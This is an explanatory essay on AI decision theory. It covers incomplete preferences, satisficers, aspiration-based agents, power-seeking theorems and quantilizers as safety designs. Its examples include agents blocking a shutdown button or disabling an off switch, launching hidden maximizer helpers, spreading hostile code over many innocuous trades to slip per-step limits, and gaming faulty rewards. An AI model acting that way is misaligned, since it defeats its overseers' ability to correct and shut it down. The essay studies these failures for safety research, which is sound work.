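John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings, and they can get stuck with mushroom when two swaps would have gotten them pepperoni.

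A contract would help. Suppose that over some period John and David will have 30 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 60 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes completely, John gains 90 units of utility and David gains nothing, so David has no reason to sign. If David gives up his veto only half of the time, at random, there are 30 swaps of each kind. They then have anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom 30 times, so each gains 30 units. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a randomized contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. If there are no three options like this, a utility function already fits the agent's preferences. They conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones, and that only utility maximizers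 have no reason to change.

They list several weaknesses themselves. For example, the two traders consider only the current swap when trading, yet they plan ahead when they draw up the contract. Thornley's reply centres on this inconsistency. If the pair can plan ahead while trading, they will see that anchovy leads to pepperoni and will accept both swaps without a contract. If they can't, they won't know what they have missed, and so have no reason to change. The remaining possibility is that an outside designer or a training process plans ahead on behalf of a short-sighted agent. That might well complete the agent's preferences, but through outside selection rather than the agent repairing itself.

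Even the designer needs to know which opportunities are common. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. In half the cases, choosing B would later lead to A-plus, and in the other half, choosing A would later lead to an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of missing an improvement is 0.5 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is, so fixing its preference in advance makes no difference.

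Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades they will face, and that Thornley's rule depends on small, tidy examples. Thornley extended the rule to uncertain trades by treating each one as a lottery. But Wentworth had also noticed that the agent in the examples never actively prefers to keep its gaps, which Thornley accepted as a serious limitation. An agent with a gap between A and B loses nothing by its own standard if it comes to prefer A. In the terms used earlier, it is reflectively consistent but may not be reflectively stable, so a design that relies on gaps needs something else to preserve them.

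In a later post, *a simple toy coherence theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell try to do without trades and adversaries. The van that never leaves its parking space wastes opportunities if some spaces are better than others, even though nobody is trying to exploit it. But the theorem tests policies against a single utility function. The agent with the egg and the album fails that test because it chooses A-plus over A while treating the album as an acceptable alternative to both. This confirms that the agent isn't maximizing a utility function, but doesn't show that it ends up with anything worse by its own standard.

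### Do the gaps close with use?

Another worry about Thornley's rule is that it limits the agent's later choices every time the agent turns something down, so after enough choices the agent might behave exactly as if its preferences were complete. Sami Petersen examined this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's version of the rule tells an agent to consider whole plans and discard any that are worse than another available plan or than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen.

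The results about gaps are more qualified. If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, none of its gaps close. If it discovers new outcomes, some gaps may close, but there is a limit. Suppose the outcomes fall into three groups, and the agent can compare outcomes within a group but not across groups. Then however many choices it has made, there will be at least three outcomes among which its choice is still arbitrary. The proof of this limit leaves out chance events.

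Wentworth objected in the comments that this only moves the problem to the start, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. It might pick a plan in which the button stays unpressed, and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen answered that following a plan is different from preferring it. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but tomorrow it may walk towards the water. This answers the charge that the agent secretly has complete preferences, but not Wentworth's question about what it would do to the button. On that question, Petersen said that Thornley's full proposal has further conditions that keep the agent from interfering with the button, but acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how an agent that met all of the conditions at once would behave.

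### Who would run the pump?

Even an agent with truly circular preferences loses nothing until it makes a series of choices that takes it round the circle. According to Bales, an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. An unlucky run of events could cause the same loss, but that is a reason to fix only the faults that are likely to lead to losses. Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection against real exploiters, who rely mostly on lies, threats and better information. For example, a fraudster can still sell worthless shares to a perfect expected utility maximizer.

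Some successful organizations tolerate circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Many company boards vote by majority anyway, in markets where bad decisions lose money. Either the losses from circular preferences are small or the benefits of voting outweigh them.

Maximizing expected utility exactly, to avoid every possible money pump, also takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent describes the world in much detail. Developers could instead put that effort into making the system better at its job. Bales expects the pressure to avoid exploitation to push AI systems towards something like expected utility maximization in situations they often meet, but doubts that it will make them exact maximizers.

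Grace defends a claim of about this strength. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then gives up the morning classes for a $1 discount. The user now pays $6 for what used to cost $5. If the assistant prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and competitors that don't waste money have an advantage over it. Grace doesn't know how strong these pressures are. They haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she notes that engineers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution that long.

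The pressure also depends on the agent seeing its behaviour as a mistake. Each swap was an improvement by the pizza eater's own standard, and Grace says it isn't clear that a truly incoherent creature should want to reform. Bales gives the example of an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. If the successor keeps the first two preferences but prefers A to C, it will pay to get A instead of C. The original AI prefers C to A, so it will see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

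### What the repaired agent would want

If the agent repairs itself, the smallest repair is usually enough. The pizza eater can drop one preference, or refuse to pay for a topping they had earlier. Dropping the preference for mushroom over onion leaves them with a consistent ranking of three toppings and no new interest in money or in controlling the pizzeria. In Grace's example, an AI that has been trading anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one settles on a rate of about 12.

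She still thinks that coherence adds at least a little to the danger, because incoherence wastes effort. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans gets less done than it would under any one of them. If all three plans are harmful, the wasted effort reduces the harm to everyone else, so the company becomes more dangerous when it settles on one plan.

But that danger comes from what the agent already wants. Omohundro's chess robot values every game it might ever win, so it has reasons to survive and acquire resources. An agent that wants to win only its current game has far fewer such reasons. Both can have coherent preferences, and no money pump could turn the second agent into the first.

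## Does a satisficer turn into a maximizer?

A satisficer may turn into a maximizer, but its decision rule rarely requires it to. People use "satisficing" for three different procedures, which has confused the argument.

### Three procedures with one name

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s for a way of searching. Simon's agent has a target, called an aspiration level, and takes the first alternative it finds that beats the target. Someone selling a house this way takes the first offer above $300,000 without finding out whether a better one was coming.

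A satisficer whose target is too high can waste effort switching between options, but that isn't maximizing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) tests a version of satisficing on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. The agent scores each option by multiplying the share of past trials it has given that option by how far the option's payoff is above or below the target. If an option pays 0.6 on average and the target is 0.5, its score rises with use and the agent settles on it. If the target is 0.9 and every option falls short, an option's score drops with use, so the agent keeps switching.

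Other people call an agent a satisficer if it maximizes a utility function with a cap, so that nine paperclips are worth as much as ninety. This agent is already a maximizer. Like the AI that had to paint one car pink, it will go to great lengths to make success slightly more probable. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent that keeps recounting the paperclips it has already made. If a recount raises the probability of having nine from 0.999 to 0.9999, it adds 0.0009 × 9 = 0.0081 to expected utility, and the utility function includes no penalty for recounting.

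In Armstrong's own argument, a "satisficer" is an agent that accepts any option whose *expected* utility reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 9, a 90% chance of having made ten paperclips is enough. The agent may also accept a strange gamble suggested by one commenter, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise none, because the expected number is 10. An agent that maximizes capped utility would much rather have nine paperclips for certain.

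### Armstrong's inequality

Armstrong's argument begins with a comparison:

E(*U* | there is an agent maximizing *U*) ≥ E(*U* | there is an agent satisficing *U*)

Unlike a satisficer, a maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. So if a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by rewriting itself as a maximizer and letting the maximizer choose the strategy. Armstrong concluded that rewriting itself is the easier way to succeed if the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple.

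The inequality holds if the two agents have the same abilities and information. Armstrong allowed one exception, where others punish an agent for being a maximizer. A commenter suggested that a satisficer might do better by making modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke resistance. But a maximizer could make the same demands if they worked best, so the exception matters only when others can tell the two agents apart. A developer could deliberately create this exception by shutting down any system that rewrites itself.

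It also follows that becoming a maximizer is good enough whenever staying a satisficer is. The weak point is the claim that becoming a maximizer is "easier", because a satisficer's rule sorts plans into acceptable and unacceptable and doesn't rank the acceptable ones by effort. Even after rewriting itself as a maximizer, the agent still has to find a strategy and carry it out. To show that a satisficer would rewrite itself, and not just that it could, Armstrong has to assume that it prefers easy plans or that it thinks of rewriting itself before it finds another acceptable plan.

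Armstrong later made the point more cautiously in *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017). If plan *p* has higher expected utility than plan *q*, a maximizer must prefer *p*. A satisficer only judges whether each plan is good enough, and if *q* is good enough, so is *p*. So a satisficer is always allowed to choose the plan a maximizer would, but it is usually allowed to choose others too.

### The game show

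Sometimes it has no other choice. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post, BruceyB, imagined Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her target. Before the toss, her expected totals are:

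- staying a satisficer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5
- becoming a maximizer: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Only the second reaches her target, so she rewrites herself.

The arithmetic is right, but the example works only under narrow conditions. Sally's rule lets her refuse the 9, since 10 would also meet her target. If she refuses the first prize with probability *p*, her expected total is 8.5 + 0.5*p*, which reaches 9 only if she is certain to refuse. She could guarantee her refusal without becoming a maximizer by making a binding promise or by raising her target to 10 if she wins the toss. The example also depends on 9 being the highest possible expected total in this game. If the last prize were 12 paperclips, her expected total would be 8.5 + 1.5*p*, and she could reach 9 by refusing one time in three.

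Sally has a problem because she makes each decision separately. Before the toss she wants to refuse the 9, but once she has won she is happy to take it. An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance and sticks to it avoids this conflict, because it commits to refusing the first prize and has no need to rewrite itself. Armstrong accepted this reply but concluded that in many situations such an agent would already behave like a maximizer. A commenter answered that it would still be closer to the original satisficer, because whenever several policies reach the threshold, it can choose among them as the original would. With a last prize of 12, for example, it could refuse half the time. Armstrong also thought that an agent with limited computing power might rewrite itself as a precaution if it wasn't sure it could work out all the right choices in advance.

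Another commenter asked why a satisficer would change if it already expected to reach its threshold. Armstrong answered that staying a satisficer might not always be enough, and that if it were, the agent would be content to stay as it was and would never get anything done. The second half of that answer seems wrong, because an agent's expectations include its own future work. A delivery robot that expects to deliver 8 parcels by its usual route already meets its target of 7 in expectation, but it still has to drive the route.

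A satisficer that has met its threshold is still free to change. To prevent this, we could require that its expected utility never fall below the threshold again, but Armstrong pointed out that the AI could then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expected utility could never fall without new information.

### Choosing among acceptable plans

A satisficer needs a rule for breaking ties, and this rule determines most of its behavior. Maximizers face ties too, as Armstrong noted, but only in the rare cases where their best plans are exactly equal.

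Suppose the delivery robot could reach its target by taking the back road, taking the motorway or rewriting itself as a maximizer. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds and starts its search with yesterday's route, it will probably never consider rewriting itself. If it picks at random from the acceptable plans, the risk depends on how many of them involve a maximizer. If it breaks ties by choosing the acceptable plan with the highest expected utility, it is already a maximizer.

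Armstrong's argument is strongest when the satisficer breaks ties in favour of the least effort, though that sounds like the mildest choice. *Mild optimization* compares such a satisficer to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, because that takes less effort than doing it. One commenter suspected that making a satisficer safe would be about as hard as writing a safe utility function. Armstrong agreed that it is very tricky to write a rule against becoming or releasing "a maximiser or something similar".

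A satisficer doesn't have to rewrite its own code to cause the same trouble as a maximizer. It could build a helper that maximizes, wait until the helper has done enough, and then stop paying attention while the helper carries on. Even a helper that isn't a maximizer could be extremely dangerous. A commenter gave the example of a machine that makes paperclips and copies of itself without searching for the best plan. *Mild optimization* proposes counting a helper's efforts as the agent's own, so that building a hard optimizer would not qualify as a mild plan but building another mild agent might. However, nobody has a general way to measure how hard a helper is optimizing. Designers of impact penalties have a similar problem with helpers.

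### A ceiling as well as a floor

If the trouble is that a satisficer accepts anything above its threshold, a designer could add an upper limit. Armstrong's *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which acts so that its expected utility falls between two numbers. It generally won't turn itself into a maximizer of the same utility function, because its expected utility would then exceed the upper limit.

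In Armstrong's example, the agent will see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its utility will be whichever one it chooses. Choosing blindly gives an average of 1/2, and always choosing the higher number gives 2/3. If the agent's range is a narrow band around 1/2, it can choose blindly. If the band is around 2/3, it has to maximize, for the same reason as Sally: its target is the best result available. In between, it might take the higher number when both are above 1/2 and choose blindly otherwise. Its average is then

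1/4 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 25/48

where the three terms cover both numbers being above 1/2, one being above, and neither being above. (Armstrong gave 19/48, which must be a slip. Choosing blindly already gives 24/48, and sometimes taking the higher number can only raise the average.) As Armstrong remarked, this policy doesn't correspond to maximizing any natural utility function.

*Agents that don't become maximisers* describes an odder case. Three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to be between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent must choose between the other two. Suppose it would choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0. Its expected utility is (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is within the range. If it reversed all three choices, it would also get 5. But if it reversed only one or two, the average would move by 5/3 or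 10/3 and leave the range. So in this situation, the two circular policies are the only ones without randomisation that meet the agent's goal, even though a trader could repeatedly take money from an agent that always chose this way.

If the actions were worth 0, 4 and 11 instead, the agent would want to commit itself before learning which action was missing, because if it had to choose between 0 and 4, neither would be acceptable. Like Sally, it has a reason to rewrite itself, but it would become an agent with circular preferences.

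The design is still not safe. An agent that aims for an expected utility between 0.8 and 1 may follow an extreme plan and deliberately add a small chance of failure, since a plan with a 90% chance of the highest possible utility and a 10% chance of none has an expected utility of 0.9. Armstrong conceded that in this respect the design "isn't really any better" than a satisficer.

### Aspirations

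Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed the idea of a two-sided target much further. Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research on agents that don't maximize. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity *equal* to a given number, which they call its aspiration. A satisficer with a target of 3 apples might accept 3,000, but an agent with an aspiration of 3 would not.

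The easiest way for an agent to hit such a target exactly is to work out the highest and lowest totals it could expect, then choose randomly between maximizing and minimizing, with probabilities that give the right average. This is a terrible solution. SatisfIA's introduction to the method describes an AI that has to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature and might toss a weighted coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

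The actual algorithm looks for less extreme actions. At each step, it calculates the range of totals it could still expect after each action. It picks one action whose expected total can be at or below the current aspiration and one whose expected total can be at or above it, and assigns each an aspiration within its own range. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average of their aspirations equal the current one. After the result, it sets a new aspiration at the same relative position within the range now possible.

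SatisfIA's example is a shopping trip. An agent can walk to a market, which always gets it there before closing time, or take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples, so it can expect between 2 and 4 apples if it takes public transport. Suppose it does so with an aspiration of 3, the middle of that range. If it arrives in time, the range becomes 3 to 6, so its aspiration becomes 4.5, the new middle, and it tosses a fair coin to choose between one pack and two. If it arrives too late, it gets nothing. The expected total is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples, which equals its original aspiration.

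*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit for no more than a euro each. It proves that the agent meets any aspiration that is possible, provided that the agent has a correct model of a finite world in which no situation recurs. The agent chooses one action freely and mixes in just enough of other actions to keep the average on target.

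The algorithm does have a maximizing step, because it makes the freely chosen action as probable as it can. But it only chooses probabilities for a short list of actions, and making one of them more probable gives it no reason to acquire resources. Dima and colleagues also found a case opposite to Armstrong's. An agent whose aspiration is "at least this much" starts out as a satisficer, but as it narrows its aspirations from step to step, it can end up with a ceiling below the maximum. It then avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer would.

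An exact target does not by itself rule out a dangerous helper. An agent with an aspiration of 3 apples could launch a helper that would collect a million with a probability of three in a million and otherwise do nothing, which yields an average of 3 apples. In the SatisfIA sequence, the project's researchers warn that unsafe ways of meeting an aspiration may be too common for a random choice to avoid them, so they want the agent to use its freedom to favour safe actions. Dima and colleagues propose judging safety by criteria such as how unpredictable the agent could make its surroundings if it malfunctioned, and how far it departs from a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. They advise against minimizing any of these scores outright, since that would bring back extreme behaviour.

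The project also assumes that developers will write the decision algorithm by hand and keep it separate from anything the system learns. This makes it harder for a maximizer to arise unintentionally, but it rules out any system that is one large neural network.

Learning has been difficult even for the parts that need it. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023), an internship project that Heitzig supervised, tested agents that learn from experience how much reward to expect. They did fairly well on bandit problems but struggled in more complex settings. Early in training they underestimated their rewards, so they began each episode with the actions that gave the most reward and overshot their target. They later learned to compensate by avoiding rewards towards the end of the episode. A maximizer only needs to rank its options correctly. If it thinks that two routes deliver 4 and 5 parcels when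 they actually deliver 8 and 10, it still picks the better one, but an agent aiming for 5 parcels picks the same route and delivers 10. One improved version caught up with a simpler method on bandits and a boat race after a million training steps, but it still did poorly on an empty grid where it only had to find the exit.

Dima and colleagues reported encouraging preliminary results for learning with a single quantity. Recent work has mostly tested related ideas. The 2026 bandit study compares Simon-style rules with each other and with a standard maximizing method. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024; updated November 2025) provides small simulated worlds for testing agents with bounded goals, such as keeping a quantity within a healthy range.

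### Danger without a collapse

All of these designs try to stop a satisficer from becoming a maximizer. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this may be the wrong thing to worry about, because a satisficer that stays a satisficer also tends to seek power. In 2021, Turner and others proved that for most reward functions in certain simple worlds, the best policies keep the agent's options open. Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that an agent can tend to seek power even if it doesn't choose the best policy.

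In their Pac-Man example, the player can let a nearby ghost kill it, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose one of these three outcomes is worth 10, another 5 and the third 0. These values can be assigned in six ways. Turner's satisficer picks with equal probability among the outcomes that reach its threshold of 5.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
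|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the six rows, both agents survive two times in three. Lowering the satisficer's threshold to 0 doesn't change this average, because the satisficer then picks one of three outcomes at random and survives in two of them. If a thousand outcomes required the agent to keep running and in one other someone had shut it down, the average chance of shutdown would be 1 in 1,001, however low the threshold.

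Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this "retargetability". An agent is retargetable if, whenever a setting of its goals makes it favour the smaller group of outcomes, swapping the values of some outcomes makes it favour the larger group instead. If there are *n* such swaps and they always lead to different settings, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the larger group as the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example, a maximizer has two such swaps, ghost with cherry and ghost with apple, and it favours survival in four rows and death in two. An agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

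In a LessWrong post of the same title, Turner lists satisficers, maximizers, minimizers and some quantilizers among the agents that the results cover. A commenter quotes Turner's earlier, broader claim that no combination of rules based only on expected utility escapes the results. So an exact target doesn't help either if the agent considers only expected totals. SatisfIA's safety criteria might help, because they depend on more than expected totals.

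### What the counting assumes

The result depends on whether utilities attach to actions or to outcomes. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down. Most settings favour the ladder if utilities attach to where the player ends up, but most favour some other action if utilities attach to the actions. The theorem also assumes an agent that can reach the outcomes it selects, so it doesn't imply that a Pac-Man pressing buttons at random will survive two times in three.

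Ranking options by what "most settings" favour can also lead in a circle. A commenter on Turner's post constructed a case with three options in which most settings favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, as in the majority vote among Alice, Bob and Carol. The commenter suggested comparing averages instead, which avoids the circle, and Turner welcomed the suggestion.

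Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes three philosophical objections to the 2021 theorem and intends them to apply to later theorems too. The theorem is about keeping options open, and an agent can do that without taking power from humanity. Power in this sense means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save whales would want that too.

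Thorstad also imagines replacing the single "shut down" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents should want to go there, and if they did, we could easily make them harmless. But if agents would ignore the number of states in Dreamland because the states are so alike, then counting outcomes is not a good guide to their behaviour.

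The last objection is that we can't learn much about an agent's likely values by rearranging the ones it has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Most ways of rearranging Thorstad's values would favour some crime against her, because there are many possible crimes, but that doesn't make Thorstad lucky not to be a criminal. Upbringing made Thorstad's actual values likely, and training might do the same for an AI's values.

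In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but proves that no suitable definition of power can rank every pair of options. One therefore often can't predict anything from the claim without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. But Tarsney's proofs assume the agent is a maximizer, so they don't settle what a satisficer would do. Turner has since become more cautious, and now thinks the 2021 paper was wrong to treat reward as the thing that trained agents pursue.

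Thorstad's last objection is strong against predictions about agents whose goals we don't know. It is weaker against a satisficer that has a known goal and is equally likely to pick any acceptable plan, because there we can count plans instead of possible goals. If the delivery robot has 1,000 plans that deliver at least 7 parcels, and 600 of them include disabling its off switch, it will disable the switch with probability 0.6. That figure comes from weighting every plan equally, including plans no human driver would think of, and we don't have to rearrange the robot's values to get it.

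## Does a quantilizer stay mild?

A quantilizer stays mild if it makes a single decision and its base distribution is trustworthy. It can stop being mild over a long series of decisions, or if a machine learned the base distribution by imitating people.

A satisficer that weighs all acceptable plans equally ignores how rarely a human would choose some of them. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that accounts for what people normally do. MIRI's announcement of her results, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer based on human actions as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

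### The algorithm

A quantilizer needs a utility function, a base distribution and a fraction *q*. It then follows three steps:

1. Rank the possible actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their probabilities under the base distribution add up to *q*. If the last action would take the total past *q*, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Pick one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to those probabilities.

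With *q* = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer that can choose only among actions the base distribution might produce. A program can approximate a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 by drawing 10,000 actions from the base distribution, ranking them and picking one of the best 100 at random.

Suppose the delivery robot has four plans and uses *q* = 0.1:

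| Plan | Human driver's probability | Expected parcels | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on the pavement | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Reorder the stops | 0.09 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Motorway | 0.30 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Back road | 0.60 | 8 | 0 |

The human delivers 8.23 parcels on average, the quantilizer 9.1 and a maximizer 10. But the maximizer always drives on the pavement, while the quantilizer does so one time in ten.

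### A limit on hidden costs

Step 3 divides the probability of each kept action by *q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If we multiply each action's probability by its cost and add up the results, we get Taylor's bound:

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution

The bound holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, even one the designers never thought of. Suppose driving on the pavement does harm equivalent to losing 50 parcels, and the robot's utility function leaves this out. The expected harm is 0.5 for the human, 5 for the quantilizer and 50 for the maximizer. The quantilizer's figure is ten times the human's, the most the bound allows.

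The bound doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer will preserve the hidden benefits of ordinary actions. These actions might have some very good and some very bad long-term effects, which cancel out on average. A quantilizer could then multiply the harm while losing the benefits that balanced it. MIRI lists this among the design's known weaknesses.

### A maximizer with a cap

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. The reason is that if a cost is 1 for a single action and 0 for all the others, the guarantee caps that action's probability at 1/*q* times its base probability. Since the cost could fall on any action, every action has such a cap. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility within these caps by raising the top-ranked actions to their caps until the probabilities add up to 1.

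So a quantilizer does maximize expected utility, but only over probability distributions that respect the caps. It can't put all its probability on the best action unless that action already has a base probability of at least *q*. Suppose the AI with the pink car is a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, and there is a one in a trillion chance that a human painter would try to use all the energy within reach. The chance that the AI would do so is at most one in ten billion, however highly it ranks the plan and however hard it searches.

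One critic has argued that a quantilizer is for practical purposes a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into log₂(1/*q*) bits, and that people had already found restrictions on an AI's output unsatisfactory. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show that this restriction fails. With *q* = 0.01, the optimizer gets about 6.6 bits, enough to pick one option out of a hundred, so whether it is safe depends on what those hundred options are.

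### Launching an optimizer

The bound also limits the chance that a quantilizer replaces itself with an unrestrained optimizer. If the base distribution gives launching one a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has at most a one in ten thousand chance of doing it. A satisficer has no such limit, because the launch may meet its threshold as well as any other good plan does. MIRI writes that maximizing "is not necessarily an effective way to quantilize".

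The protection disappears if *q* is too small. With *q* at one in a million, the quantilizer could launch the optimizer every time. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of launching it may be too high if the result would be a catastrophe, since the bound only limits how much worse the quantilizer can be than its base distribution.

An advantage of using human behaviour as the base distribution is that it doesn't include rewriting oneself as a maximizer, because people can't do that. But people do build AI systems, and a distribution of what AI researchers do at work might give substantial probability to building an optimizer.

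### Three steps in a row

Suppose launching the optimizer takes three steps, and a human would take each one with probability 0.01 after taking the ones before it. The human would complete all three with probability one in a million. A robot that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01 can make each step 100 times as likely and the whole sequence a million times as likely, so it could launch the optimizer with certainty.

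If the robot instead draws one plan for all three steps, from the best 1% of the plans a human might follow, the limit is again one in ten thousand. It could also keep the total factor at 100 by using a larger *q* at each step. For three steps, *q* would be 0.01^(1/3), or about 0.22. For a thousand steps, it would be about 0.995, so the robot could discard only the worst 0.5% of actions at each step.

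Choosing everything at once is safer, but it makes the robot less useful. Suppose a human's choices make the daily total vary along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one parcel. A robot that quantilizes each day separately with *q* = 0.01 gains about 2.7 parcels a day over the human. If it quantilizes all 100 days at once, good and bad days mostly cancel out, and the 100-day total has a standard deviation of only 10 parcels, so the robot gains about 27 parcels in total, or 0.27 a day.

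Repeated quantilizing would be safe if the total harm were just the sum of the harm from each step. Each step's expected harm would be at most 1/*q* times the human's, so the sum would be too. But some harm comes only from the combination of steps. Taylor imagined an AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes each equally likely. Another computer records the choices as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. By choosing the right sequence, the AI could write the code of a hostile AI without ever making a single trade more than twice as likely as it was under the base distribution.

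Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended quantilizing to problems in which an agent moves through a finite set of states. Kosoy assumes that each state has a hidden penalty and that the penalties add up over time. The agent then maximizes

average reward − *η* × (largest factor by which it increases the time spent in any state)

where *η* sets how cautious it is. The comparison is with the time a trusted policy would spend in each state. The agent may take an unusual action if it leads somewhere ordinary, but pays heavily for reaching states that the trusted policy almost never reaches. Kosoy proved that a computer can find such a policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The policy usually needs to randomize, while an ordinary optimal policy never does.

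This would catch the share-trading AI only if the states include what the other computer has recorded. If the model includes only the share price and the account balance, the states in the dangerous sequence look normal.

### When imitation is the better choice

A quantilizer has a higher expected utility than its base distribution, but its hidden costs may be higher too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the exchange is worthwhile. Carey splits an action's true value into an explicit part, which the agent can calculate, and a hidden part. The only thing known about the hidden part is that human demonstrations lose at most *k* from it on average. The strategy with the best guaranteed result then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be:

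- If actions can be far worse than they look but not far better, quantilizing offers the best guarantee, which is the quantilizer's explicit value minus *k*/*q*.
- If there is a limit to how much worse they can be, either optimizing or imitating offers the best guarantee.
- If they can be far better or far worse, only imitation offers any guarantee.

Even in the first case, the right *q* depends on the problem. If driving on the pavement does harm worth 50 parcels, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 scores 9.1 − 5 = 4.1 and the human scores 8.23 − 0.5 = 7.73, so imitating the human is better. If the harm is worth only 5 parcels, the quantilizer does best, scoring 8.6 against 8.18 for the human and 5 for the maximizer.

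Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. In Mountain Car, the agent had to drive up a hill to a finish line but got its reward for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward but got its reward for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, which an agent can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by copying the human demonstrations with the highest rewards.

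The quantilizers beat the optimizing agents in all three tasks. In Hopper, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This isn't the pattern expected from the theory, because the guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. Carey suggests that the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, so the guarantee might not carry over to them.

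### Would it keep randomizing?

There is a standard argument that no agent would choose to remain a quantilizer. The robot in the table picks randomly between plans worth 9 and 10 parcels. It would deliver more by always picking the 10-parcel plan, so by its own utility function it should rewrite itself to stop randomizing. In general, a random mixture of actions can have the highest expected utility only if every action in the mixture does.

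*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, a post on LessWrong, replies that this holds only for agents that judge their options by a single utility function. An agent might instead have a set of utility functions and judge each option by the one that gives it the lowest score. Suppose action A is worth 10 according to one function and 0 according to another, and action B is the reverse. Either action alone scores 0 in the worst case, while a coin toss between them scores 5, so this agent prefers to randomize.

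A quantilizer is an agent of this kind. Its set contains every utility function whose average difference from the one it was given, over the base distribution, is at most a fixed amount. The difference could be enormous for an action that the base distribution almost never produces, so putting all its probability on one such action is very risky. The post proves that the agent never expects to do better by switching to another utility function or another set, provided it updates its set in the right way as it learns about the world. Awkwardly, that update depends on what the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise.

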